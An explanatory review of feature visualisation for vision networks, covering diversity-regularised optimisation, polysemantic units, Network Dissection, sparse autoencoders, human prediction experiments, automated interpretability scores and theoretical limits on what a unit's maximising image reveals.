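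Real images can mislead when the things they show tend to appear together. If every photograph that activates a unit shows an aeroplane against a blue sky, we cannot tell from the photographs whether the unit responds to the aeroplane or the sky. Gradient ascent can, in principle, separate the two because it can produce an image of one without the other. Ghiasi and colleagues examined such a case, a gravel feature whose top photograph showed a lizard.

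Synthetic images can contain misleading artefacts because their content depends partly on the regularisation. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, places all these methods on one scale, from ascent without any regularisation to searching a dataset. Searching a dataset amounts to the strictest possible regularisation, since it allows only images that someone took. Moving along the scale exchanges one kind of error for the other, so it makes sense to use both synthetic and dataset images and to examine closely any unit for which they suggest different interpretations.

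In vision transformers, cropping may also leave out the cause of the activation, because patches exchange information. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that top images explain a feature well only if the feature is confined to one part of the image.

### Optimising several images at once

Early attempts to get variety out of optimisation relied on real images. Wei and colleagues clustered a network's activations on the training set and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune averaged 15 similar photographs and started the optimisation from that average, then did the same with other groups.

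Olah and his co-authors use a simpler method that needs no photographs. They optimise several images at once and add a diversity term that penalises similarity between them. Comparing pixels would be a useless way to measure similarity, because shifting a dog's face ten pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel but shows nothing new about the unit.

They borrowed a measure from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. For each image they compute the Gram matrix of a layer, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

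$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} h_n[x,y,i]\; h_n[x,y,j].$$

The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix keeps no record of where anything was. They then write each matrix out as one long list, $\mathrm{vec}(G)$, and take the cosine similarity of every pair of images $a$ and $b$:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}.$$

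The procedure maximises this term together with the unit's activation. Activations are never negative in a network like GoogLeNet, so each similarity lies between 0 and 1.

Take a layer with two channels, one for curves and one for fur, and three positions:

| Image | Curve channel | Fur channel | Gram matrix, written out | Similarity to image A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: furry curve on the left | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
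| B: furry curve on the right | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| C: curve on the left, fur on the right | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 0, 4 | 0.71 |
| D: fur only | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.5 |

Moving the furry curve across the image does not lower the similarity. Separating the fur from the curve lowers it, and removing the curve lowers it further. If the unit responds to fur with or without a curve, image D doesn't reduce its activation, and the procedure will find an image like it.

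Channel 143 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a seems to respond to the texture of fur, but its ordinary optimised image contains two eyes and edges that curve downwards, so anyone who saw only that image would think the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but all have the texture of fur. The dataset examples also fit a fur detector better than a head detector, since they include a spoon whose colour and texture happen to be close to dog fur.

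For other channels, the images are all variations on one idea. Those for channel 97 of the same layer show four different arrangements of curves, and those for channel 9 of mixed5a show several kinds of ball.

The diversity term can also put irrelevant things into an image, such as eyes, an example given by Olah and his co-authors. The absence of a feature is therefore better evidence than its presence. If an image without eyes strongly activates channel 143, eyes are not necessary to activate it, whereas eyes in an image for some other channel may be there only because the other images lacked them. The method also doesn't separate images as a person might want, for example by putting footballs in one image for the ball channel and golf balls in another. Clusters of real photographs separate such cases more naturally, although they may help less in predicting what the network does with different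 data.

### Mixed units

Channel 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Cats and foxes look similar, but it's hard to name a visual property that cats share with cars and that other objects lack.

Varying the starting point does not always reveal that a unit responds to a mixture of things. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that for units in the fully connected layers near a network's output, the ascent often produced the same hybrid from every starting point. One unit always gave a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. Because the picture of a mixed unit can look like a single strange object, a researcher should check it against real images before naming it.

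A mixed unit also makes later units in the network harder to describe. If a later unit has a large positive weight from channel 55, we can't tell from the weight whether cats or cars are relevant to it. Olah and his co-authors conclude that neurons are not necessarily the right elements for describing a network. The natural alternative is a direction, but a layer of 512 channels has infinitely many, so we need a reason to pick one over another.

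### Single units against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that individual units were special. They collected the held-out images with the highest activation for a single unit, then those with the highest $h(x)\cdot v$ for a random direction $v$, using a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For one unit in the digit network, the top images were 0s, 5s and 6s with a rounded lower stroke, while for one random direction they were mostly 5s. In both networks, the images for random directions appeared to have as much in common as those for units.

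This is a weak test because Szegedy and colleagues judged a few rows of images by eye, and people are good at finding something that ten pictures share. Late layers also place similar images close together, so the images furthest along any direction tend to come from one or two groups.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a count. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labelled images, mostly pixel by pixel, with colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each channel they found the activation that only 0.5 per cent of positions exceed. They enlarged the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the area above that threshold. Then they compared the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that carries a given label, over the whole dataset:

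$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two areas of 1,000 pixels each need to overlap by only 77 pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

They applied this to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, which has 256 channels. They then multiplied the layer's output by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new "unit" was a random mixture of all 256 channels, and counted the matched concepts again. The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the count less.

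The rotation destroys no information. If the rest of the network computes $g(h)$ and the rotated layer is $r = Qh$, then a network that first undoes the rotation, $g(Q^{T}r)$, gives the same output for every image. The two layers are equally good for classification and differ only in how well their axes line up with concepts people have names for. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the study, repeats the test on AlexNets trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and finds a large drop in this alignment in both.

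The test depends on the list of concepts, because a unit that detects a concept missing from Broden scores badly. Human raters found 194 of the 256 channels in a comparable AlexNet interpretable, and accepted the automatic label for 71 per cent of those. In the first layer, where Broden has few suitable labels, they accepted 37 per cent. But this limitation affects rotated and unrotated axes alike, so it can't easily explain the 80 per cent drop.

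The two findings are compatible. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the few strongest images for a direction share something. Bau and colleagues used a harder test, whether everything above a threshold fits one label, which a random direction can fail even if it passes the first.

There is also a reason to expect units to be special. A convolutional layer replaces negative totals with zero separately for each unit, so a unit can output zero for every image without its pattern. Other directions have no such cut-off. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) makes this argument for the feed-forward layers of language models, and cites work by Khosla and colleagues in which the units of convolutional networks lie close to the best available axes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) is consistent with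 the argument, since it reports that units are more interpretable if they are active while others are inactive. The argument might also explain why Ghiasi and colleagues got readable pictures from a transformer's feed-forward layers but not from its queries, keys and values, which don't pass through such a cut-off.

This doesn't show that single units are the best directions, though. Bau and colleagues compared them with random mixtures of all 256 channels, and a carefully chosen mixture of three or four channels might do better than either.

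### Sparse autoencoders in vision models

A common explanation for mixed units, which Ghiasi and colleagues offered for transformers, is that a layer represents more patterns than it has units. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and represents a cat as (1, 0), a bicycle as (0, 1) and a car as (0.71, 0.71). The first unit then responds to both cats and cars. This works as long as cats and bicycles rarely appear together, since the layer would represent a cat beside a bicycle much like a car.

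A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover the patterns from a layer's activations. It learns to reproduce the activations from a list of numbers called latents, which is usually longer than the layer. Its encoder computes the latents, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent. Training penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many latents, so each latent tends to end up with a pattern that occurs on its own in the data.

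In the simplest version,

$$z = \max\big(0,\; W_e(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b, \qquad L = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|.$$

With latents for cat, bicycle and car, the autoencoder can copy the activations (0.71, 0.71) exactly in two ways. It can use 0.71 of cat and 0.71 of bicycle, at a penalty of 1.42$\lambda$, or 1 of car, at a penalty of $\lambda$, so the penalty favours car. Other versions of the autoencoder drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest latents.

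Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1. Channel 359 of layer mixed3b responds to curves in two different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into two single-curve latents and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the double-curve latent became weaker and the single-curve latents became stronger, which suggests that the double-curve latent was a failure of the autoencoder and not something the network represents. Another channel, which responded to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have shown systematically that they are typical.

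In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measured the improvement in the image half of CLIP. They scored each unit and each latent by the average similarity of pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. They computed the similarities with a separate image model, DINOv2. The best original unit scored 0.01 in each of the five places they tested. When their stronger type of autoencoder had no more latents than the layer had units, its best latent scored between 0.82 and 0.86, and at the last layer about 90 per cent of its latents scored better than the units.

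The gap between the latents and the original units is probably smaller than it looks. The score rescales activations so that a unit's lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A latent is zero for most images, so only the images that activate it count. The original units in this part of a transformer can be negative, so an ordinary image falls in the middle of the scale and still counts towards the score. With many ordinary images, the score moves towards the similarity of two random photographs, so a unit whose strongest activations all come from koala images could still score close to zero.

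Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units or latents, and asked which set was more focused. Across 1,000 questions, participants agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time, from 56 per cent when the two scores were nearly equal to 94 per cent when they were very different. However, the scores depend strongly on which model supplies the similarities, according to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026).

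Autoencoders with cleaner latents also reproduce the original activations less accurately. The autoencoder reproduced 31 per cent of the variance in CLIP's activations with one active latent per image, 67 per cent with 20, and 75 per cent with 50. A list of well-described latents from the autoencoder with 20 active latents may therefore leave out a third of what the layer does.

Pach and colleagues illustrated their latents with real images only. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues also synthesised images to illustrate theirs in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained one set of 6,144 latents on three image models together: DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet vision transformer. At each training step they encoded one model's activations and used the resulting latents to rebuild the activations of all three. More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in each model.

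Thasarathan and colleagues then used MACO to make a synthetic picture of the same latent for each model. One latent looked simple on real photographs, where it marked brown grass, but its synthetic pictures for some of the models contained birds. They take this as a sign that animals also influence the latent, which the photographs had not suggested. Testing the latent on photographs of birds without grass would settle whether this is right. The synthetic pictures also showed that many simple patterns appear at a much larger scale in DINOv2 than in the other two models.

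It is less clear that these latents are the network's own elements. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each model, only 38 per cent of the shared latents had a close match in the vision transformer's autoencoder, 26 per cent in DINOv2's and 23 per cent in SigLIP's. Some difference is expected, because joint training favours patterns that all three models represent. Still, the directions an autoencoder finds depend on its training as well as on the network.

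A latent can also seem to respond to unrelated things when it actually responds to one shared property. *SALVE* describes a latent that responds to both churches and petrol pumps. The images that activate it most strongly show old, column-shaped pumps, and the shared property is a tower-like shape. Someone looking only at class labels would have grouped this latent with the cat-and-car channel. Weakening its influence on the output reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but barely affected churches, presumably because the network can also recognise a church by other features.

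Sparse autoencoders have nonetheless become a common starting point. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares how well people understand different vision models, and uses only sparse autoencoder latents to avoid mixed units.

### Describing one unit

The same procedure works for a channel, a direction or a latent:

1. **Record exactly what the number is.** Note the network, the layer, the index and whether the activation is for one position or the maximum over the image. For a latent, add the autoencoder's settings and how much of the layer's variance it reproduces.
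2. **Run at least several thousand held-out images.** Keep the highest activation and the number of images in each of ten equal intervals.
3. **Look at about ten random images from every interval.** Write a first description, then count how many images in each interval fit it. A description that fits ten out of ten at the top and two out of ten in the middle covers only part of what the unit does.
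4. **Optimise one image from several random starts, then a set of four or more with the diversity term.** Save the settings, and compare each picture's activation with the highest activation on a real image. A picture that falls far short of it is poor evidence about the unit.
5. **List every disagreement between the real and synthetic images.** For the grass latent this would be the birds.
6. **Turn the description into predictions that could fail.** *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes testing by controlled experiment a requirement for any explanation of a vision model. For channel 143 of mixed4a, one would predict a high activation for a fur coat and a low one for a hairless dog, find new photographs of both, and record the results including the misses.
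7. **If the description needs the word "or", look for a shared property.** If there is none, call the unit mixed and list its parts with the share of examples that each accounts for. Then check whether a sparse autoencoder splits it, and whether the split survives a change in the penalty.

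## Testing whether the picture describes the unit

If a picture describes a unit, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit responds to images they have not seen. Researchers have tested this by showing people pictures made for a unit, then asking which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The answers show whether the pictures help people predict the response, and whether they help more than a handful of real photographs, which are much easier to collect.

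### The prediction test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment on hidden units. It used GoogLeNet and the 2017 recipe with its diversity term. Each trial tested one channel, whose activation was averaged over all positions. A participant saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it least. Between the two sets were two photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant chose which photograph they thought activated the channel more, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. There was no time limit.

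The references were either synthetic images or photographs from ImageNet. Some trials in the first experiment had no references, which shows how well people can guess from the two photographs alone. That experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and tested 45 channels from GoogLeNet's nine main layers. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and tested 80 other channels.

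| Experiment | References for each channel | Synthetic, % correct | Natural, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82 | 92 |
| Second | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72 | 91 |
| Second | 1 strong | 65 | 73 |

Guessing gives 50 per cent, and people without references did little better. Synthetic images therefore help, but photographs help more. The raw percentages understate the gap because they include correct guesses. If a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, the proportion correct is $k + (1-k)/2$. The 82 per cent scored with synthetic images would then mean knowing the answer in 64 per cent of trials, and the 92 per cent scored with photographs would mean knowing it in 84 per cent. The same calculation gives 44 and 82 per cent for the second experiment.

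Participants were also more confident with natural references, and they gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Some described the synthetic images as exhausting to interpret. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly, so a lack of training probably does not explain the poorer results with synthetic images.

Critics of feature visualisation had suspected that researchers publish only the pictures that are easy to read. To test this, Borowski and colleagues included nine channels chosen because their pictures looked interpretable. People did slightly better on these than on the 36 randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not significant. Even for these nine, natural reference images helped people more than the feature visualisations did.

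### What the design leaves out

The main limitation is the choice of photographs. Borowski and colleagues ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by how strongly they activate the channel. The correct photograph came from ranks 91 to 110 and the wrong one from the 20 lowest. A participant could therefore answer every question correctly without knowing anything about the channel's response to the other 99 per cent of images. The researchers chose this design to measure the best performance people can reach, and they warn that less extreme photographs might give a different result.

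Participants may also answer correctly by recognising what activates the channel only weakly. Someone who sees nothing in common among the strong references may still notice that one of the two photographs resembles the weak ones, and choose the other. Three participants said the weak references were important to their decisions.

The test photographs are natural images, which may give natural references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how units behave on natural images. They add that supporters of synthetic images see independence from the dataset as an advantage, because it should show more precisely what a unit responds to. Any such precision did not help people predict responses to photographs.

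The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The averaging may partly explain this, since the channel objective fills a picture with copies of a pattern that a photograph usually contains once or twice. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation at the activation that photographs reach, the pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The readable pictures therefore show the channel at activations above those the photographs produced. This isn't true of every network and method, since Görgün and colleagues found that MACO and Fourier pictures usually activated hidden units of ResNet50 less than the strongest real patches did.

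### Covering part of a photograph

People can predict a unit's response without knowing its cause. If aeroplanes always appear against a blue sky, as in the earlier example, a person who wrongly believes that an aeroplane unit detects sky will still choose the right photograph. Synthetic images should be most advantageous for identifying the cause.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering parts of photographs. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square filled with the average colour of the pixels it covered. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more. Someone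 who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which the eye is visible.

The experiment covered 18 channels, two from each of nine layers. Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that matters most
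- no references.

The group without references was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the group with synthetic images and 66 to 67 per cent for the other three groups. All four kinds of reference helped significantly, but none was significantly better than another, not even the blurred photographs, which point directly to the important patch.

Two simple rules that use no information about the channel came close to these results. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was correct 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covers the patch with less contrast. People with references did only about four percentage points better.

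Two of the researchers who designed the task also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The square is a more serious limitation, because it covers 16 per cent of the image and can't isolate an eye from the face around it. In some pairs the two copies also produced similar activations, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. With error margins of 3 to 5 points on each average, the experiment would probably have shown a large advantage for synthetic images but could have missed a small one.

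Results also varied between channels. One channel seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black, which people recognised easily, but they did worse than chance on another channel. An average over channels therefore gives little information about any particular picture.

Fel and colleagues used the same covering task, with a control group that saw no pictures. MACO's pictures helped people do the task, but those from the 2017 recipe gave no significant benefit. A better method can therefore help with this task, at least for class outputs.

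### Larger and newer networks

Since GoogLeNet dates from 2014, its units might be harder to understand than those of newer networks. We might expect larger networks to have clearer units because they have room to give each pattern its own unit, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the prediction test on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million ImageNet photographs. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks.

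With natural references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Neither network size nor the amount of training data made a practical difference, and people scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic references helped less than photographs for every network the researchers tested them on. The researchers did not make synthetic images for the transformers because they thought one step of Ghiasi and colleagues' method was hard to justify.

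Comparing networks by their synthetic images is less certain than comparing them by photographs, because researchers had tuned the 2017 recipe on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried to correct for this by stopping each run at a comparable relative activation and searching for a suitable strength of the diversity term, but the other settings may still have favoured GoogLeNet. The only clear improvement came from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the earlier observation that such networks give less noisy pictures. Even for this ResNet-50, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images.

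The same researchers then tested the limitation that Borowski and colleagues had acknowledged. For two versions of ResNet-50, they kept the references but chose less extreme test photographs. The easiest new condition used photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. Accuracy with natural references fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

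This could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its maximum and to something else at moderate activations, like the earlier unit that responds strongly to dog faces and more weakly to carpet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, which they take as a sign that the unit behaves the same way throughout. This is weak evidence, because the activations for two kinds of image can easily overlap and combine into a smooth distribution. Either way, the references show what the unit responds to most strongly, but they don't give people enough information about images that activate it only slightly less.

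Units that were easy to understand from photographs producing extreme activations were not necessarily easy to understand from photographs producing less extreme ones. A unit that does well at the top of its activation range therefore still needs to be tested at lower activations.

### Automated scores

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 dollars. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look, instead of people to choose between the test photographs. Its results agreed with people's for the early layers of ResNet-50, but were less accurate for later layers.

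Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a newer similarity measure trained on human judgements. Let $E^+$ be the strong references for a unit and $E^-$ the weak ones, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a test photograph $q$ and the references in $E$. For each test photograph, the program calculates how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

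$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the photograph that really activates the unit more and $q^-$ is the other, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs.

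Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.40 to the weak ones, and $q^-$ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.20 and −0.10, so the gap between them is 0.30. If $\alpha$ is 6, $p$ is about 0.86. If both photographs resemble the two sets equally, $p$ is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The researchers set $\alpha$ using 5 per cent of the units that people had already rated. Over all the rated units, the correlation between the program's scores and people's was 0.80. About 30 people had rated each unit, so the human scores contain chance variation, and the best correlation one could expect was about 0.82. The correlation for LPIPS on the same units was about 0.5.

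They also used the score to predict how well people would do on untested units. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the prediction test to 236 new participants. People did better than average on the high-scoring units and worse than average on the low-scoring ones, as predicted. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers chose the units before collecting the answers.

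The score made it possible to compare 835 networks and more than 70 million units. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Researchers base much of what they believe about feature visualisation on GoogLeNet, which may give them too favourable an impression of other networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, as expected if a shortage of units forces a layer to mix patterns.

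In an exploratory comparison, one network layer and two kinds of sparse autoencoder did not differ systematically in score. Pach and colleagues had measured large gains from autoencoders in CLIP, but their measure probably exaggerates the gains. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different models and measures, but the benefit of an autoencoder evidently depends on how one measures it.

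The program's scores match human results almost as closely as the data allow, but the meaning of a high score is less clear. The program compares whole images without forming a hypothesis about what the unit detects, which suggests that people, too, may often solve the test by general resemblance. In a ResNet-50 with random weights, the average score was above chance, apparently because many of the units respond to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. A unit can therefore score well because its extreme images look alike, even if it contributes little to classification.

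Most of these scores used photographs as references. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used synthetic images instead, the score still ranked networks much as people did, with a correlation of 0.95. That result is based on averages for whole networks, so it is weaker support for using the score to judge the synthetic picture of a single unit.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) divides interpretability into several measures. Clarity is how easily people can see what a unit's example images have in common, and polysemanticity is whether the examples show several distinct things. Other measures compare units and count redundant ones. In user studies, the computed measures often did better than individual participants. Separating clarity from polysemanticity is useful because the average similarity between a unit's example images can be low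 either when the unit responds to two clear patterns or when it responds to nothing recognisable.

### Comparing how the network processes pictures and photographs

Tests with human participants can't show whether a poor result comes from the picture or from the people looking at it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a test that needs no participants. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

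They made pictures of GoogLeNet's class outputs with the 2017 recipe. They chose class outputs because nobody disputes what these units should respond to. For each layer, they measured how similar two images' activations are with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from least to most active. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give 0. They calculated three averages for each layer $l$:

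- $\rho_{\text{same}}$, between photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- $\rho_{\text{diff}}$, between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- $\rho_{\text{vis}}$, between a class picture and photographs of that class.

The first two serve as upper and lower bounds, which gives the scale

$$S_l = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

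A score of 1 means the network processes the picture as it would another photograph of the class, and 0 means the picture is no closer to the class than an unrelated photograph is. For example, suppose the network's activity correlates at 0.40 for two cat photographs, 0.30 for a cat and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 for the cat picture and a cat photograph. The score is then 0.2. The first two correlations are needed as bounds because any two images produce partly similar activity, so a correlation of 0.32 can't be interpreted on its own.

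The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a synthetic picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Other measures of similarity gave the same results. Some rise near the end is unavoidable, because the procedure optimises the picture to activate the class output. Geirhos and colleagues also note that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the network reached them by the same route.

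A difference in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat have different textures but show the same animal. A difference in the middle layers is more serious, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe these layers as detecting patterns and parts of objects. A picture that shows what makes something a cat should activate the units for ears and fur.

A good synthetic picture could also score below 1 because it leaves out the sofa and carpet that often accompany a cat in photographs. That omission would not explain a score near 0, since the picture would still share the cat itself with the photographs.

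Geirhos and colleagues applied the test only to the class outputs of one network, using one visualisation recipe. Pictures of channels in the middle of a network, which have fewer layers before them, might do better or worse. VITAL, a newer method, adjusts its images to match the activations of real photographs, so a high score would partly confirm that the optimisation worked. Geirhos and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a picture to be right.

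They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its pictures no longer match its behaviour on real images. They therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on these pictures.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Better optimisation might improve the pictures, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even to perfect ones. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, and gives an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation supplies the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and both activations:

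$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

A user applies some rule $D$ to this information to predict $f(x)$ for every other image $x$. One rule is always available, which is to predict the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image. Its error is never more than half the range. The theorem says that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule $D$ and any function $f$ in several broad classes, there is another function $f'$ in the same class with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

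$$\sup_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2},$$

where $\sup_x$ means the largest error over all images.

For example, suppose a unit has a single input, and its activation is lowest at $x=0$, where it is 0, and highest at $x=1$, where it is 1. One possible function rises to 0.99 by $x=0.01$ and then slowly to 1. Another stays below 0.01 until $x=0.99$ and then rises steeply to 1. Both increase throughout, but at $x=0.5$ the first is about 0.99 and the second about 0.01. A user who sees only the extremes can't tell which function the unit computes, so any prediction for $x=0.5$ will be wrong by at least about 0.49 for one of them.

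Geirhos and colleagues asked what a user would have to know about the function beforehand to do better. They also considered the easier task of saying only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

| What the user knows about the function | Can predict the activation, even roughly? | Can tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
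| It is made of straight pieces, always increases, or is convex | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for weighted sums is surprising because these functions are so simple. For example, $f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $g = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are both lowest when the two pixels are black and highest when both are white. But when only the first pixel is white, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. We can tell from the all-white image that both weights are positive, but not which is larger.

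This result depends on allowing every pixel its full range. In the earlier four-pixel example, a penalty on overall contrast made the optimised image equal to the unit's weights, which would let a user recover the whole function. The choice of constraint can make a picture more informative, but the same penalty doesn't reveal the whole function for neural networks in general, because they can behave differently in different regions of the input space.

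The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, which must hold for every function in a class and every possible image, including noise that no camera would produce. Trained units are not arbitrary functions, and people in the prediction test did much better than chance, so pictures can be informative without a guarantee. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer photographs, because an unrestricted function could do anything on images outside a finite set of examples. The theorem does rule out inferring a unit's general behaviour from the picture alone, without testing the unit on other images.

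### How much of the criticism the method's defenders accept

Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualisation useful for analysing hidden representations. They recommend using it to explore what a unit might detect, but advise against using it to confirm a guess about what the unit detects. They also recommend combining it with other methods, including dataset examples, though they note that people can manipulate those too.

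In 2017, the method's originators, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They used synthetic images alongside photographs, and compared the two to explain the fur channel. The experiments therefore count against a stronger claim than theirs, that someone can know what a unit does from a synthetic image alone.

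The experiments also weaken one argument for using synthetic images, which is that optimisation should separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. In the covering task, synthetic images gave people no measurable advantage of this kind, and adding them to photographs did not help either. A synthetic image may still suggest a hypothesis that photographs would not, as with the birds in the grass latent. None of these studies tested that use, in which a researcher examines one unit for hours and runs further tests, because they measured what people learn from a set of images in a few seconds.

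### Checks before relying on a picture

How thoroughly a researcher checks a picture should depend on how it will be used. If it only suggests what to examine next, comparing it with real images may be enough. Before making a claim about the unit, the researcher should run the following tests, using images that were not used to write the description.

1. Give the picture to someone who has not seen the unit's other images, and ask them to choose the stronger photograph in 20 pairs from the two ends of the range. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.
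2. Repeat the test with nine photographs as references and with none, using different people or different pairs. If the photographs work as well as the picture, the picture adds nothing to this kind of prediction.
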